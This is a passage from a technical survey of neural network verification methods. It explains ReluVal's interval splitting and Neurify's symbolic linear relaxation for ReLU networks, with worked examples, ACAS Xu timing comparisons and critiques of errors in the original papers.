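Together the two boxes cover every input, so the output lies in [2, 20] and the property holds. Halving x instead gives output ranges of [1, 20] and [2, 21], which leaves the second box undecided. The choice of which input to split therefore matters even in this small network.

### How fast the bounds converge

Wang and colleagues prove that splitting can make the bounds as tight as one likes. Let w(X) be the width of the box's widest side, and cut every side into N equal parts. The excess width, meaning the width of the computed output range minus that of the true range, is then at most

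2L · w(X) / N.

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the interval calculation, so on any box inside X, the computed output interval is at most L times as wide as the box. The proof also relies on inclusion isotonicity, as the soundness argument for naive intervals did.

The bound holds because, on each small box, the computed interval is at most L · w(X)/N wide and contains at least one output that the network produces. It therefore cannot extend above the true maximum, or below the true minimum, by more than that width. Adding the errors at the two ends gives the factor of 2. The proof is for naive intervals, but the result also applies to ReluVal's bounds, which are never looser.

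In the aircraft example, the width of the naive output interval is 3 times the width of x's range plus 4 times the width of y's, so L is 7. The wider input range has width 4, so the formula limits the excess to 56/N. The actual excess is 12/N, because the computed range is [6 − 6/N, 16 + 6/N] and the true range is [6, 16].

Wang and colleagues expect faster convergence for stable networks, whose outputs change little when their inputs do. But L describes the interval calculation, not the network. If a network computes 2x − x, its output changes as fast as its input, but the naive output interval is three times as wide as the input interval. A network whose weights largely cancel can therefore be stable and still have a large L.

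The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the search will finish. If the permitted maximum in the aircraft example were 16, the naive upper bound of 16 + 6/N would never reach it. Symbolic intervals solve this case immediately, but they can fail in the same way at an unstable ReLU. Suppose two neurons both compute x, for x in [−1, 2], and the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Repeated halving never cuts this range at 0, so one box always has 0 in its interior. In that box, ReluVal replaces both upper expressions with a positive constant and cannot prove that the output is at most 0. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) calls ReluVal a complete method, but this holds only if there is a gap between the true output range and the limit.

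### The number of boxes

The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the refined bounds contains a mistake. It takes the union

F(X₁,₁, …, X_d,₁) ∪ … ∪ F(X₁,N, …, X_d,N),

where Xⱼ,ᵢ is the i-th part of input j's range and d is the number of inputs. This union has only N boxes. The first combines the first part of every input's range, the second combines the second parts, and so on, so the boxes lie along the diagonal of the input box and leave the rest uncovered.

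For example, let the output be x − y, with both inputs in [0, 1], and take N = 2. The two diagonal boxes are [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1]. Each gives an output interval of [−0.5, 0.5], but the true range over the whole input box is [−1, 1]. Covering the whole box takes every combination of parts, or N^d boxes for d inputs, and the convergence bound holds for their union. The mistake does not affect ReluVal's search, because the two halves of a split box always cover the whole box.

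The method suits networks with few inputs because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With a uniform grid, making the error ten times smaller takes 10⁵ times as many boxes for 5 inputs. For 784 inputs, halving each range just once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. ReluVal needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it splits only undecided boxes, but the growth can still be exponential.

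### Choosing which input to split

ReluVal splits the input with the largest estimated effect on the output. It estimates this effect from bounds on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. A ReLU has a derivative of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. During the forward pass, ReluVal records [1, 1] for a ReLU that is always on, [0, 0] for one that is always off and [0, 1] for an unstable one.

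A backward pass then starts from the last layer's weights and multiplies them by the recorded ReLU intervals, then by the weights of the layer before. It continues this way to the inputs, using interval arithmetic at each step. For every input j, the result is an interval that contains the output's derivative with respect to j at every point of the box.

The smear value of input j is the largest absolute value in this interval times the width of the input's range:

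Sⱼ = max |∂f/∂xⱼ| · w(Xⱼ).

The smear value of input j is an upper bound on how much the output can change when j crosses its range and the other inputs stay fixed. In the aircraft network, the derivatives are 1 for x and 2 for y, and the widths are 2 and 4. The smear values are therefore 2 and 8, so ReluVal splits y, the choice that proves the property. Changing units can change which input is widest, but it doesn't change the smear values, because measuring a distance in kilometers instead of meters divides its width by 1,000 and multiplies its derivative by 1,000.

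Unlike this formula, the pseudocode in the ReluVal paper multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient interval without taking absolute values, so an input with a derivative in [−9, −1] would rank below one with no effect. For networks with several outputs, Liu and colleagues add up the absolute values over all outputs.

### Inputs with a monotone effect

ReluVal also uses the gradient bounds to check whether the output is monotone in an input. If the derivative with respect to that input never changes sign over the box, the output's extremes occur at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two endpoints and no longer needs to split it.

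This can recover precision that symbolic intervals lose. In the earlier example with one unstable neuron, f = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y + 1), with x in [1, 3] and y in [0, 2]. The unstable neuron contributes a derivative in [0, 1], and the backward pass gives

∂f/∂x = 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1] and ∂f/∂y = 1 + [0, 1] − 1 = [0, 1].

Neither derivative is ever negative, so f is lowest at (1, 0), where it equals −1, and highest at (3, 2), where it equals 1. The exact range is therefore [−1, 1], whereas symbolic intervals alone gave [−3, 2].

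Wang and colleagues argue that a value between the endpoints cannot cause a violation unless an endpoint does too. This is true for a single inequality, but not always for several at once. Suppose a violation requires both t − 0.6 and 0.4 − t to be negative, with t in [0, 1]. Both quantities are monotone and neither endpoint causes a violation, but t = 0.5 does. For the argument to hold for such properties, the quantities must all increase or all decrease with the input.

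### The ACAS Xu networks

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal mainly on the aircraft system ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains why ACAS Xu uses neural networks. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes.

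Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), and a strong left or right turn (3° per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Every network has 300 ReLUs.

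Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for these networks, and Wang and colleagues added five. Each property specifies an input box and a condition on the scores. Property 5, for instance, requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left.

### Reluplex

ReluVal's main competitor in these tests was Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends the simplex method. Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds by repeatedly adjusting variables that are out of range. Reluplex represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.

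Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs, which often fixes other ReLUs without a split. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties of two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the optimization solver Gurobi solved three, and none of the four SMT solvers solved more than two. Reluplex was thus a strong baseline in 2018, and researchers still build on it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, uses it in a framework for convolutional networks.

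### Running times

The table rounds the times that Wang and colleagues report. "Over" means that Reluplex reached a time limit. A time given for several networks is the total for all of them.

| Property | Required result | Networks | Reluplex (s) | ReluVal (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | over 443,561 | 14,603 | over 30× |
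| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1× |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2× |
| 4 | Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32× |
| 5 | Near, from the left: strong right | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107× |
| 6 | Far away: "clear" | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729× |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9× |
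| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069× |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7× |
| 10 | Far away: "clear" | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165× |
| 11 | Near, from the left: strong right scores better than "clear" | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 158× |
| 12 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580× |
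| 13 | Far away, any direction: "clear" | 1 | over 172,800 | 148 | over 1,166× |
| 14 | Near, from the left, after a strong turn: strong right | 2 | over 172,811 | 289 | over 598× |
| 15 | Near, from the right, after a strong turn: strong left | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 36× |

ReluVal was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen properties, but the speedup ranged from about 1× on property 2 to more than 24,000× on property 12. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200×, without saying how they averaged. The mean of the fifteen speedups is about 2,300×, mostly because of property 12, and the median is 107×. Dividing Reluplex's total time by ReluVal's gives only 8.5×, because property 2 alone takes up two thirds of ReluVal's total. All three figures are underestimates because Reluplex reached its time limit on some properties. It may also have done so on property 8, where its recorded time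 of 43,200 seconds is exactly twelve hours.

Properties 1, 2 and 12 use the same input box, so its size doesn't explain why ReluVal took an average of 325 seconds per network on property 1, about 3,450 on property 2 and 0.1 on property 12. Unlike most of the others, property 2 usually fails. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks, and later judged the behavior acceptable. On a network where the property fails, ReluVal can stop only when the midpoint of some box happens to be a counterexample, which may explain the long search.

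### How many cores each tool used

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the number of processor cores is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe a single 8-core machine without graphics processors in their abstract, but a 16-core server in their implementation section. The Neurify paper reprints the same times and gives 8 cores. None of these descriptions includes the number of cores Reluplex used, and Katz and colleagues give no number for their own tests either. The Reluplex times Wang and colleagues report are 12% to 24% longer than the original ones on properties 3 to 6, 9 and 10, so they probably reran Reluplex on their own hardware.

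ReluVal can use extra cores to analyze separate boxes at the same time. Some parts of the search go much deeper than others, which at first left most threads idle while a few kept splitting, so Wang and colleagues added a procedure that moves work from the deeper parts to idle threads. They present parallelism as an advantage over solvers, which are hard to parallelize, and it is one for a user waiting for an answer. However, a speedup that comes partly from extra cores is weaker evidence that the bounds are efficient. If Reluplex used one core and ReluVal made full use of 8 or 16, the median speedup per core would be between about 7 and 13, and ReluVal would have used more computation than Reluplex on properties 2, 3 and 9.

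*NNV* (2020), which presents another verification tool, repeated part of the comparison using 4 cores for all computations. Reluplex took 28,454 seconds on property 3 and ReluVal took 416, a speedup of 68. On property 4 they took 11,880 and 27 seconds, a speedup of 440. The original table gave speedups of 2 and 32. Both tools found violations on three of the 45 networks and proved the property on the other 42. ReluVal ran 46 times faster on property 3 than it had in 2018, despite using fewer cores, so its version or settings had probably changed. The repeat confirms that ReluVal was much faster on these two properties, but the speedups differ too much between the two comparisons for the exact ratios to mean much.

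### Finding and locating violations

Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for adversarial examples by following gradients from a starting input. On 40 ACAS Xu cases with known violations, the attack found 24 with 50 random starting points and 6 with 10. ReluVal found all 40. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they selected the cases, and if they used ReluVal to select them, it was guaranteed to find all 40.

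ReluVal can also continue after the first counterexample to separate safe parts of the box from unsafe ones. In the earlier test, where only the intruder's distance varied, between 400 and 10,000, the network had to advise a strong right turn. ReluVal split this range into about 262,000 pieces. It proved 163,915 of them safe, found a counterexample in each of 98,229 others, and left one undecided. All the violations were at distances above 6,402.36. A designer could use these results to avoid using the network on inputs it handles wrongly.

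### The contribution of each technique

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured how much each technique reduced the search depth, the number of successive splits needed to reach a decided box.

| Technique | Cut in greatest depth | Cut in average depth | Cut in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing inputs by smear value | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
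| Endpoints for monotone inputs | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Wang and colleagues compared symbolic intervals with naive propagation with splitting, and the smear value with splitting the inputs in a fixed order. Small cuts in depth save a lot of time because each level can double the number of boxes. A full search tree of depth 20 ends in about a million boxes, compared with about a thousand at depth 10. Symbolic intervals were the most important of the three techniques, though Wang and colleagues don't say which properties they averaged over.

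ReluVal's best-known figure for symbolic intervals, an 85.67% cut in estimation error, appears only in the paper's introduction. No table supports it, and the paper doesn't specify the networks or boxes. The figure measures error in the output bounds, whereas the cut in depth concerns the number of splits needed to decide a property.

A rough calculation shows that the two reported figures are roughly consistent, although it does not confirm the 85.67%. An 85.67% cut makes the error about 7 times smaller. The error of naive intervals shrinks in proportion to the width of the boxes, so naive propagation would have to cut each input's range into about 7 parts to match it, which takes 2.8 halvings per input. With five inputs, that is 14 extra levels of splitting and about 16,500 times as many boxes. Symbolic propagation does six times as much work per box on these networks, so it would save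 about 99.96% of the time.

### Results on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues also tested ReluVal on a network with many inputs, the 784-input MNIST network from the previous section, which classifies 98.28% of test images correctly. They allowed every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount ε, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. ReluVal proved that no such change could alter the classification for 956 of 1,000 random test images at ε = 1 and for 721 at ε = 2. As ε rose to 5, this share dropped quickly toward zero and timeouts increased. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal always timed out on MNIST networks at ε = 5 and above.

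The introduction to the ReluVal paper gives a more favorable figure of 39.4% of 5,000 images proven robust for ε up to 5, again without a table. This appears to pool the five tests of 1,000 images each. If so, there were 1,970 proofs in total, with 1,677 for ε = 1 and ε = 2 and 293 for the three larger values combined.

Input splitting hardly helps here because each pixel contributes so little. If a first-layer neuron gives all 784 pixels equal weight, halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's interval by only 0.06%. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) also describes input splitting as inefficient for high-dimensional inputs. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) does too, but adds that input splitting works with any activation function, including smooth ones such as tanh. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification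 via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), verifiers for ReLU networks now rely mainly on splitting neurons into their on and off cases.

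## Neurify's symbolic linear relaxation (2018)

Neurify propagates symbolic intervals through weighted sums and stable ReLUs in the same way as ReluVal. At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal usually replaces the neuron's symbolic expressions with constants. Neurify instead scales and shifts the expressions, which preserves part of their dependence on the inputs. Wang and colleagues call this rule symbolic linear relaxation.

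### From a triangle to two parallel lines

Suppose the input ẑ of a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. Over this range the graph of the ReLU has two straight pieces, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from there to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed this graph in a triangle by placing three linear constraints on the output z:

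z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

The last constraint is the line through the two ends of the graph. All three corners of the triangle lie on the graph, so no smaller convex region contains the graph.

Ehlers gave these constraints to a linear programming solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The method starts with l and u from naive interval propagation. It then uses the solver to minimize and maximize every node's value, builds smaller triangles from the results, and can repeat the process. Wang and colleagues criticize the method for using the naive bounds, which make the triangles too large, but this criticism applies only to the starting values. Each round takes two solver calls per node, whereas symbolic intervals need only matrix multiplications.

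A symbolic interval has one lower and one upper expression, so it cannot hold all three constraints. The triangle has a single upper edge, which settles the upper expression. For the lower one there is a choice, because any line λẑ with a slope λ between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Neurify uses the slope of the upper edge, u/(u − l), which gives two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · ẑ ≤ ReLU(ẑ) ≤ u/(u − l) · (ẑ − l).

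In the first layer with unstable ReLUs, a neuron's weighted sum ẑ equals a linear expression Eq in the network's inputs. Substituting Eq for ẑ gives the neuron's new lower and upper expressions, which are also linear in the inputs.

In the earlier example with one unstable neuron, b = x − y ranges over [−1, 3], so the slope is 3/4. Neurify bounds the output of b's ReLU between 0.75(x − y) and 0.75(x − y) + 0.75, whereas ReluVal uses the constants 0 and 3 as bounds.

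| Region around the ReLU | Area in general | Area for b |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle (Ehlers) | −ul/2 | 1.5 |
| Parallelogram (Neurify) | −ul | 3 |
| Rectangle (ReluVal) | u(u − l) | 12 |

Neurify's region is much smaller than ReluVal's, but Liu and colleagues point out that it is not a subset, because its lower line can drop below zero. For b, the line falls to −0.75 at ẑ = −1, although a ReLU never returns a negative value.

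### The maximum error

The error of the upper line is its height above the ReLU, which is u(ẑ − l)/(u − l) for negative ẑ and −l(u − ẑ)/(u − l) for positive ẑ. The error rises from 0 at ẑ = l to its maximum at ẑ = 0, then falls back to 0 at ẑ = u.

The lower line touches the ReLU at ẑ = 0 and moves away from it on both sides. Its error is −uẑ/(u − l) for negative ẑ and −lẑ/(u − l) for positive ẑ, so it is largest at the two ends of the range. Both lines have the same maximum error:

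−ul/(u − l).

For b, Neurify's maximum error is 3/4, while ReluVal's constants have an error of up to u, which is 3. In general, Neurify's maximum error equals ReluVal's multiplied by −l/(u − l), the share of the input range that is negative. The gain is therefore largest for neurons that are almost always on. For an input in [−0.1, 5], ReluVal's error can reach 5, while Neurify's stays below 0.1. For an input in [−5, 0.1], the neuron is almost always off and the maximum errors are nearly equal, at 0.1 for ReluVal and 0.098 for Neurify.

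The formula can also be written as 1/(1/u + 1/|l|), so the error grows with both u and |l|. Loose bounds on a neuron's input therefore loosen its relaxation, which widens the bounds in later layers. Wang and colleagues describe the final output error as exponential in the error introduced at each node. Under the update formulas, however, a gap between two expressions passes through a layer of stable ReLUs in proportion to its size. The factor of proportionality can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

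### Why no other lines have a smaller maximum error

Wang and colleagues prove by contradiction that no other line has a smaller maximum error, with separate calculations for the upper and lower lines. Their proof for the upper line omits a term from one inequality, giving k·l ≥ 0 instead of k·l + m′ ≥ 0, but the conclusion is correct. Reviewer 1 sketched a shorter proof in the published conference reviews.

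A valid upper line must be at least 0 at ẑ = l and at least u at ẑ = u. Neurify's upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), so it takes exactly these minimum values, and every other valid upper line lies on or above it between l and u. It is therefore the tightest upper line, however the error is measured.

If a valid lower line has maximum error m, raising it by m gives a line that is never below the ReLU and never more than m above it. The raised line is a valid upper line, so its maximum error is at least −ul/(u − l), and therefore m is too.

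Lowering the best upper line by −ul/(u − l) gives a line that reaches this minimum:

u/(u − l) · (ẑ − l) + ul/(u − l) = u/(u − l) · ẑ.

This is Neurify's lower line. The two lines are parallel because each is the other one shifted by the maximum error.

### The example with one unstable neuron

The example network computes f = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(c), where a = x + y, b = x − y and c = y + 1, for x in [1, 3] and y in [0, 2]. Only b is unstable.

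| Quantity | Lower expression | Upper expression | Neurify's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | x + y | x + y | [1, 5] |
| ReLU(b) | 0.75x − 0.75y | 0.75x − 0.75y + 0.75 | [−0.75, 3] |
| ReLU(c) | y + 1 | y + 1 | [1, 3] |
| f | 0.25x + 0.75y − 1.75 | 0.25x + 0.75y − 1 | [−1.5, 1.25] |

The network subtracts ReLU(b), so f's upper expression uses b's lower line and f's lower expression uses b's upper line. The true range of f is [−1, 1]. ReluVal's interval, [−3, 2], is 3 wider than the true range, while Neurify's is 0.75 wider.

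The upper bound of 1.25 comes from the corner x = 3, y = 2. There b is 1 and its lower line is 0.75, so Neurify subtracts 0.25 too little. The lower bound of −1.5 comes from the corner x = 1, y = 0, where b is also 1 but its upper line is 1.5, so Neurify subtracts 0.5 too much. Both errors are smaller than the maximum of 0.75 because neither line is farthest from the ReLU at b = 1.

Neurify's relaxation also gives tighter bounds in some cases where ReluVal does no better than naive interval arithmetic. For x in [−1, 1], both ReLUs in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) are unstable, and ReluVal bounds the sum by [0, 2]. Neurify bounds each ReLU between two lines of slope 1/2 in its input. The lower lines add up to 0.5x − 0.5x = 0, and the upper lines to 0.5(x + 1) + 0.5(1 − x) = 1. The resulting interval, [0, 1], is the exact range of the sum, which equals |x|.

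### Deeper layers and separate relaxation

After the first layer with unstable ReLUs, a neuron's lower and upper expressions, Eq_low and Eq_up, generally differ, so each has its own range over the box. The range of Eq_low is [l_low, u_low], and the range of Eq_up is [l_up, u_up]. The ReLU is unstable if l_low is negative and u_up is positive.

Neurify relaxes Eq_low and Eq_up independently, each over its own range, an approach that Kern and colleagues later named separate relaxation. Using the whole range [l_low, u_up] for both, with the common slope u_up/(u_up − l_low), is sound, but Wang and colleagues observe that it is not the tightest relaxation.

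Separate relaxation works because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Since Eq_low ≤ ẑ ≤ Eq_up throughout the box, the output satisfies

ReLU(Eq_low) ≤ ReLU(ẑ) ≤ ReLU(Eq_up).

It is therefore enough to find a linear expression below ReLU(Eq_low) and another above ReLU(Eq_up). Each expression leaves two possibilities:

- If Eq_low can be positive, it takes both signs, and Neurify multiplies it by its own slope, λ_low = u_low/(u_low − l_low). If it is never positive, ReLU(Eq_low) is 0 everywhere, so the new lower expression is 0.
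- If Eq_up can be negative, it takes both signs, and Neurify uses the upper line with the slope λ_up = u_up/(u_up − l_up). If it is never negative, ReLU(Eq_up) equals Eq_up, so the expression stays as it is.

Combining the two choices gives four cases.

| Can Eq_low be positive? | Can Eq_up be negative? | New Eq_low | New Eq_up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (u_low ≤ 0) | Yes (l_up < 0) | 0 | λ_up(Eq_up − l_up) |
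| No (u_low ≤ 0) | No (l_up ≥ 0) | 0 | Eq_up |
| Yes (u_low > 0) | Yes (l_up < 0) | λ_low · Eq_low | λ_up(Eq_up − l_up) |
| Yes (u_low > 0) | No (l_up ≥ 0) | λ_low · Eq_low | Eq_up |

Wang and colleagues print conditions next to these results, but only those for the pair 0 and λ_up(Eq_up − l_up) are correct. For both results that keep Eq_up unchanged, they print u_low > 0 and l_up ≤ 0. These conditions allow Eq_up to be negative, and a negative expression cannot be an upper bound on a ReLU's output.

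They print the conditions for scaling both expressions as u_low ≤ 0 and l_up > 0. A negative u_low would make λ_low negative and turn a negative lower expression into a positive one. If Eq_low ranged over [−3, −1], for example, the slope would be −1/2 and the new "lower bound" would reach 1.5, although the ReLU's output could be 0. The conditions are a misprint, since the text below the equation says that both expressions can take either sign in this case. Liu and colleagues give the correct conditions, with separate rules for Eq_low and Eq_up.

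ReluVal also keeps Eq_up when it is never negative, but it sets the lower expression of every unstable neuron to 0.

#### The second layer of the example

The example continues with a neuron that computes ReLU(f + 1). Adding 1 to f's expressions gives

Eq_low = 0.25x + 0.75y − 0.75 and Eq_up = 0.25x + 0.75y.

The lower expression ranges over [−0.5, 1.5] and the upper one over [0.25, 2.25]. Neurify scales the lower expression because it can be positive, and keeps the upper one because it is never negative. The slope is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75, so the new lower expression is 0.1875x + 0.5625y − 0.5625. Neurify computes an output range of [−0.375, 2.25], compared with a true range of [0, 2] and ReluVal's [0, 3].

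Before this ReLU, the two expressions differed only by the constant 0.75. Afterwards, only one has been multiplied by 0.75, so they are no longer parallel. Separate relaxation typically has this effect. The lower slope is never larger than the upper one, because u_low is at most u_up and l_low is at most l_up. The slopes are equal only if the ratio of upper to lower bound is the same for both ranges.

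With the common range [−0.5, 2.25], both expressions would have a slope of 2.25/2.75, or about 0.82, and a maximum error of 0.41. Separate relaxation has a maximum error of 0.375 for the lower expression and none for the upper one. In general, neither error can exceed that of the common range, because the error grows as the range widens at either end.

These errors are distances from ReLU(Eq_low) and ReLU(Eq_up), not from the neuron's true output. Wang and colleagues describe their relaxation as the closest possible to the actual output, but Brix and Noll (2020) object in *Debona* that the proof does not show this. In the example, f + 1 equals min(x, y), which is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Leaving Eq_low unscaled would also have been sound, and at x = 3, y = 2, where the true output is 2, it would have given a lower bound of 1.5 instead of 1.125.

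#### What the program does

The published program apparently does not use separate relaxation. According to Brix and Noll, it scales a neuron's two expressions by the common slope u_up/(u_up − l_low), assuming that they differ only by a constant. The assumption then remains true from layer to layer, because weighted sums of parallel expressions are also parallel.

Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, likewise report that the latest version of Neurify stores one expression per neuron and error terms instead of two expressions. Parallel lines suit this design because the gap between them is constant, so a single number describes it exactly. Neither paper establishes whether the version Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 worked this way. The values in the examples here follow the separate relaxation in the Neurify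 paper.

### Where ReluVal's bounds are tighter

Neurify's smaller maximum error does not guarantee tighter output bounds. Replace c = y + 1 in the example with c = x, so that

f = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x).

The first and last ReLUs are stable, so f = y − ReLU(x − y), and its true range is [−3, 2]. ReluVal bounds ReLU(x − y) between 0 and 3, so f lies between y − 3 and y, which gives the exact range [−3, 2]. Neurify's upper bound on f is the expression y − 0.75(x − y) = 1.75y − 0.75x. It reaches 2.75 at x = 1, y = 2, so Neurify's interval is [−3, 2.75].

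The extra 0.75 comes from the part of the lower line that lies below zero. At x = 1, y = 2, the unstable neuron's input is −1 and its ReLU returns 0. ReluVal's lower bound of 0 is exact there, but Neurify's is −0.75, and subtracting it raises the upper bound on f by 0.75. In the original version of the example, the upper bound came from a corner where b was positive and the sloped line was tighter than the constant 0.

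More generally, if both tools start from the same expressions for a neuron's input, Neurify's upper expression is never above ReluVal's, because Neurify's line reaches u_up only at the end of the range, while ReluVal uses the constant u_up throughout. Neurify can therefore be looser at that neuron only through its lower expression, at inputs where Eq_low is negative. This can loosen either end of the output interval, because the output's upper bound uses the lower expressions of neurons with negative weights, and its lower bound uses those of neurons with positive weights.

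Neurify's bounds can be wider than those from naive interval propagation, which ReluVal's never are. One example is the earlier two-layer network, where ReluVal's bounds matched the naive ones. Its first layer computes s = 2x + y and t = −3x + 4y, for x in [−2, 2] and y in [−1, 3], and its second computes p = 4ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(t) and q = 2ReLU(s) + ReLU(t).

Naive intervals bound p by [−36, 28], and Neurify bounds it by about [−38.3, 31.5]. Neurify's lower bound comes from x = −2, y = 3, where s = −1. Its lower line for ReLU(s) equals −0.58 there instead of 0, and multiplying by the weight of 4 gives an error of −2.3. Relaxing p's ReLU adds further error, and Neurify's interval for the final output, ReLU(q) − 2ReLU(p), is the widest of the three methods.

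| Output | True range | Naive intervals | ReluVal | Neurify | ReluVal and Neurify combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| f with c = y + 1 | [−1, 1] | [−5, 4] | [−3, 2] | [−1.5, 1.25] | [−1.5, 1.25] |
| ReLU(f + 1), from the same f | [0, 2] | [0, 5] | [0, 3] | [−0.375, 2.25] | [0, 2.25] |
| ReLU(f + 1) − ReLU(d), from the same f, with d = ReLU(a) − ReLU(c) + 1 | [−3, 0] | [−5, 5] | [−3, 0] | [−3, 0.75] | [−3, 0] |
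| f with c = x | [−3, 2] | [−5, 4] | [−3, 2] | [−3, 2.75] | [−3, 2] |
| ReLU(q) − 2ReLU(p) | [−33, 18.9] | [−56, 32] | [−56, 32] | [−65.2, 34.5] | [−56, 32] |

The last column gives the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. This is sound because ReluVal's interval and Neurify's interval both contain the true range, so their overlap does too. The combined interval is never wider than either one, but computing it takes roughly two propagations instead of one.

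Intersecting the two rules' intervals at every neuron, not just at the output, can help further. For q, ReluVal's rule gives [0, 32] and Neurify's gives about [−4.5, 24.3], so q must lie in [0, 24.3]. Its ReLU is always on, so Neurify can leave q's expressions unchanged instead of relaxing them.

The expressions themselves are harder to combine. The larger of two lower expressions is a valid lower bound at each point, but it is generally not linear. A single symbolic interval cannot store it, so the analysis must discard one of the two expressions.

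### Other choices of the lower line

Reviewer 1 of the paper by Wang and colleagues doubted that minimizing the maximum error was the right way to choose the lower line. The upper line is the best at every point of the range, but a lower line that is better for positive inputs is worse for negative ones. The reviewer gave the example of a neuron known to be positive in most of the search. A steeper lower line would then be more accurate for those positive inputs, even though its maximum error is larger.

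The best slope depends on the rest of the network, as the two versions of f show. If the lower line for b has slope λ, the upper bound on f is 2 − λ when c = y + 1 and 2 + λ when c = x.

| Slope of b's lower line | Upper bound on f with c = y + 1 | Upper bound on f with c = x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4, as in Neurify | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| True maximum | 1 | 2 |

The unstable neuron has the same range and outgoing weight in both networks, but a slope of 1 is exact in one network and a slope of 0 is exact in the other. No rule based only on l and u can therefore choose the correct slope in both cases. Neurify's slope limits the error in both networks but is not the best choice for either.

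Brix and Noll changed the criterion to minimize the sum of the lower line's errors at the two ends of the range instead of the larger of the two. With slope λ, the error is −λl at the lower end and (1 − λ)u at the upper end, so the sum is u − λ(u + l). This is smallest at λ = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and at λ = 0 if u is smaller. Their rule, which they call zero bounding, therefore either keeps the lower expression unchanged or replaces it with 0.

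Minimizing the area between the lower line and the ReLU leads to the same choice, because that area is λl²/2 + (1 − λ)u²/2. For b, the area is 0.5 with slope 1, 1.5 with Neurify's slope and 4.5 with slope 0. Kern and colleagues choose between the slopes 0 and 1 in this way and combine this with separate relaxation, using the range of Eq_low for the lower line and that of Eq_up for the upper one. Henriksen and Lomuscio also use area to define the best lines for S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid, but they keep Neurify's parallel lines for ReLUs, even though Neurify's lower line minimizes the area only when u = |l|.

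Brix and Noll tested the new lower line by comparing two versions of their program Debona, one with Neurify's parallel lines and one with zero bounding. On six fully connected networks for handwritten digits, zero bounding cut the average running time by 18% to 87%. These averages cover only the images that both versions and Neurify decided within an hour. On a convolutional network, zero bounding raised the number of images proven robust from 674 to 865 out of 1,000.

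The results support the reviewer's doubt, but they do not isolate the effect of the slope, because zero bounding also required Brix and Noll to compute the lower and upper expressions independently, which Neurify's program does not do. On the network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the new version proved 59 images robust instead of 17, but found counterexamples for 224 instead of 252. Brix and Noll suggest that the new bounds change the order of the search, so that it does not reach some counterexamples within the time limit.

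## Splitting neurons: Neurify's search and its results

When Neurify's relaxed bounds are too loose to prove a property, it splits an unstable neuron instead of an input. One case assumes the neuron's weighted sum is positive, so its ReLU is on, and the other assumes it is zero or negative, so its ReLU is off. Neither case needs a relaxation at that neuron. Wang and colleagues call this search directed constraint refinement.

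### The search loop

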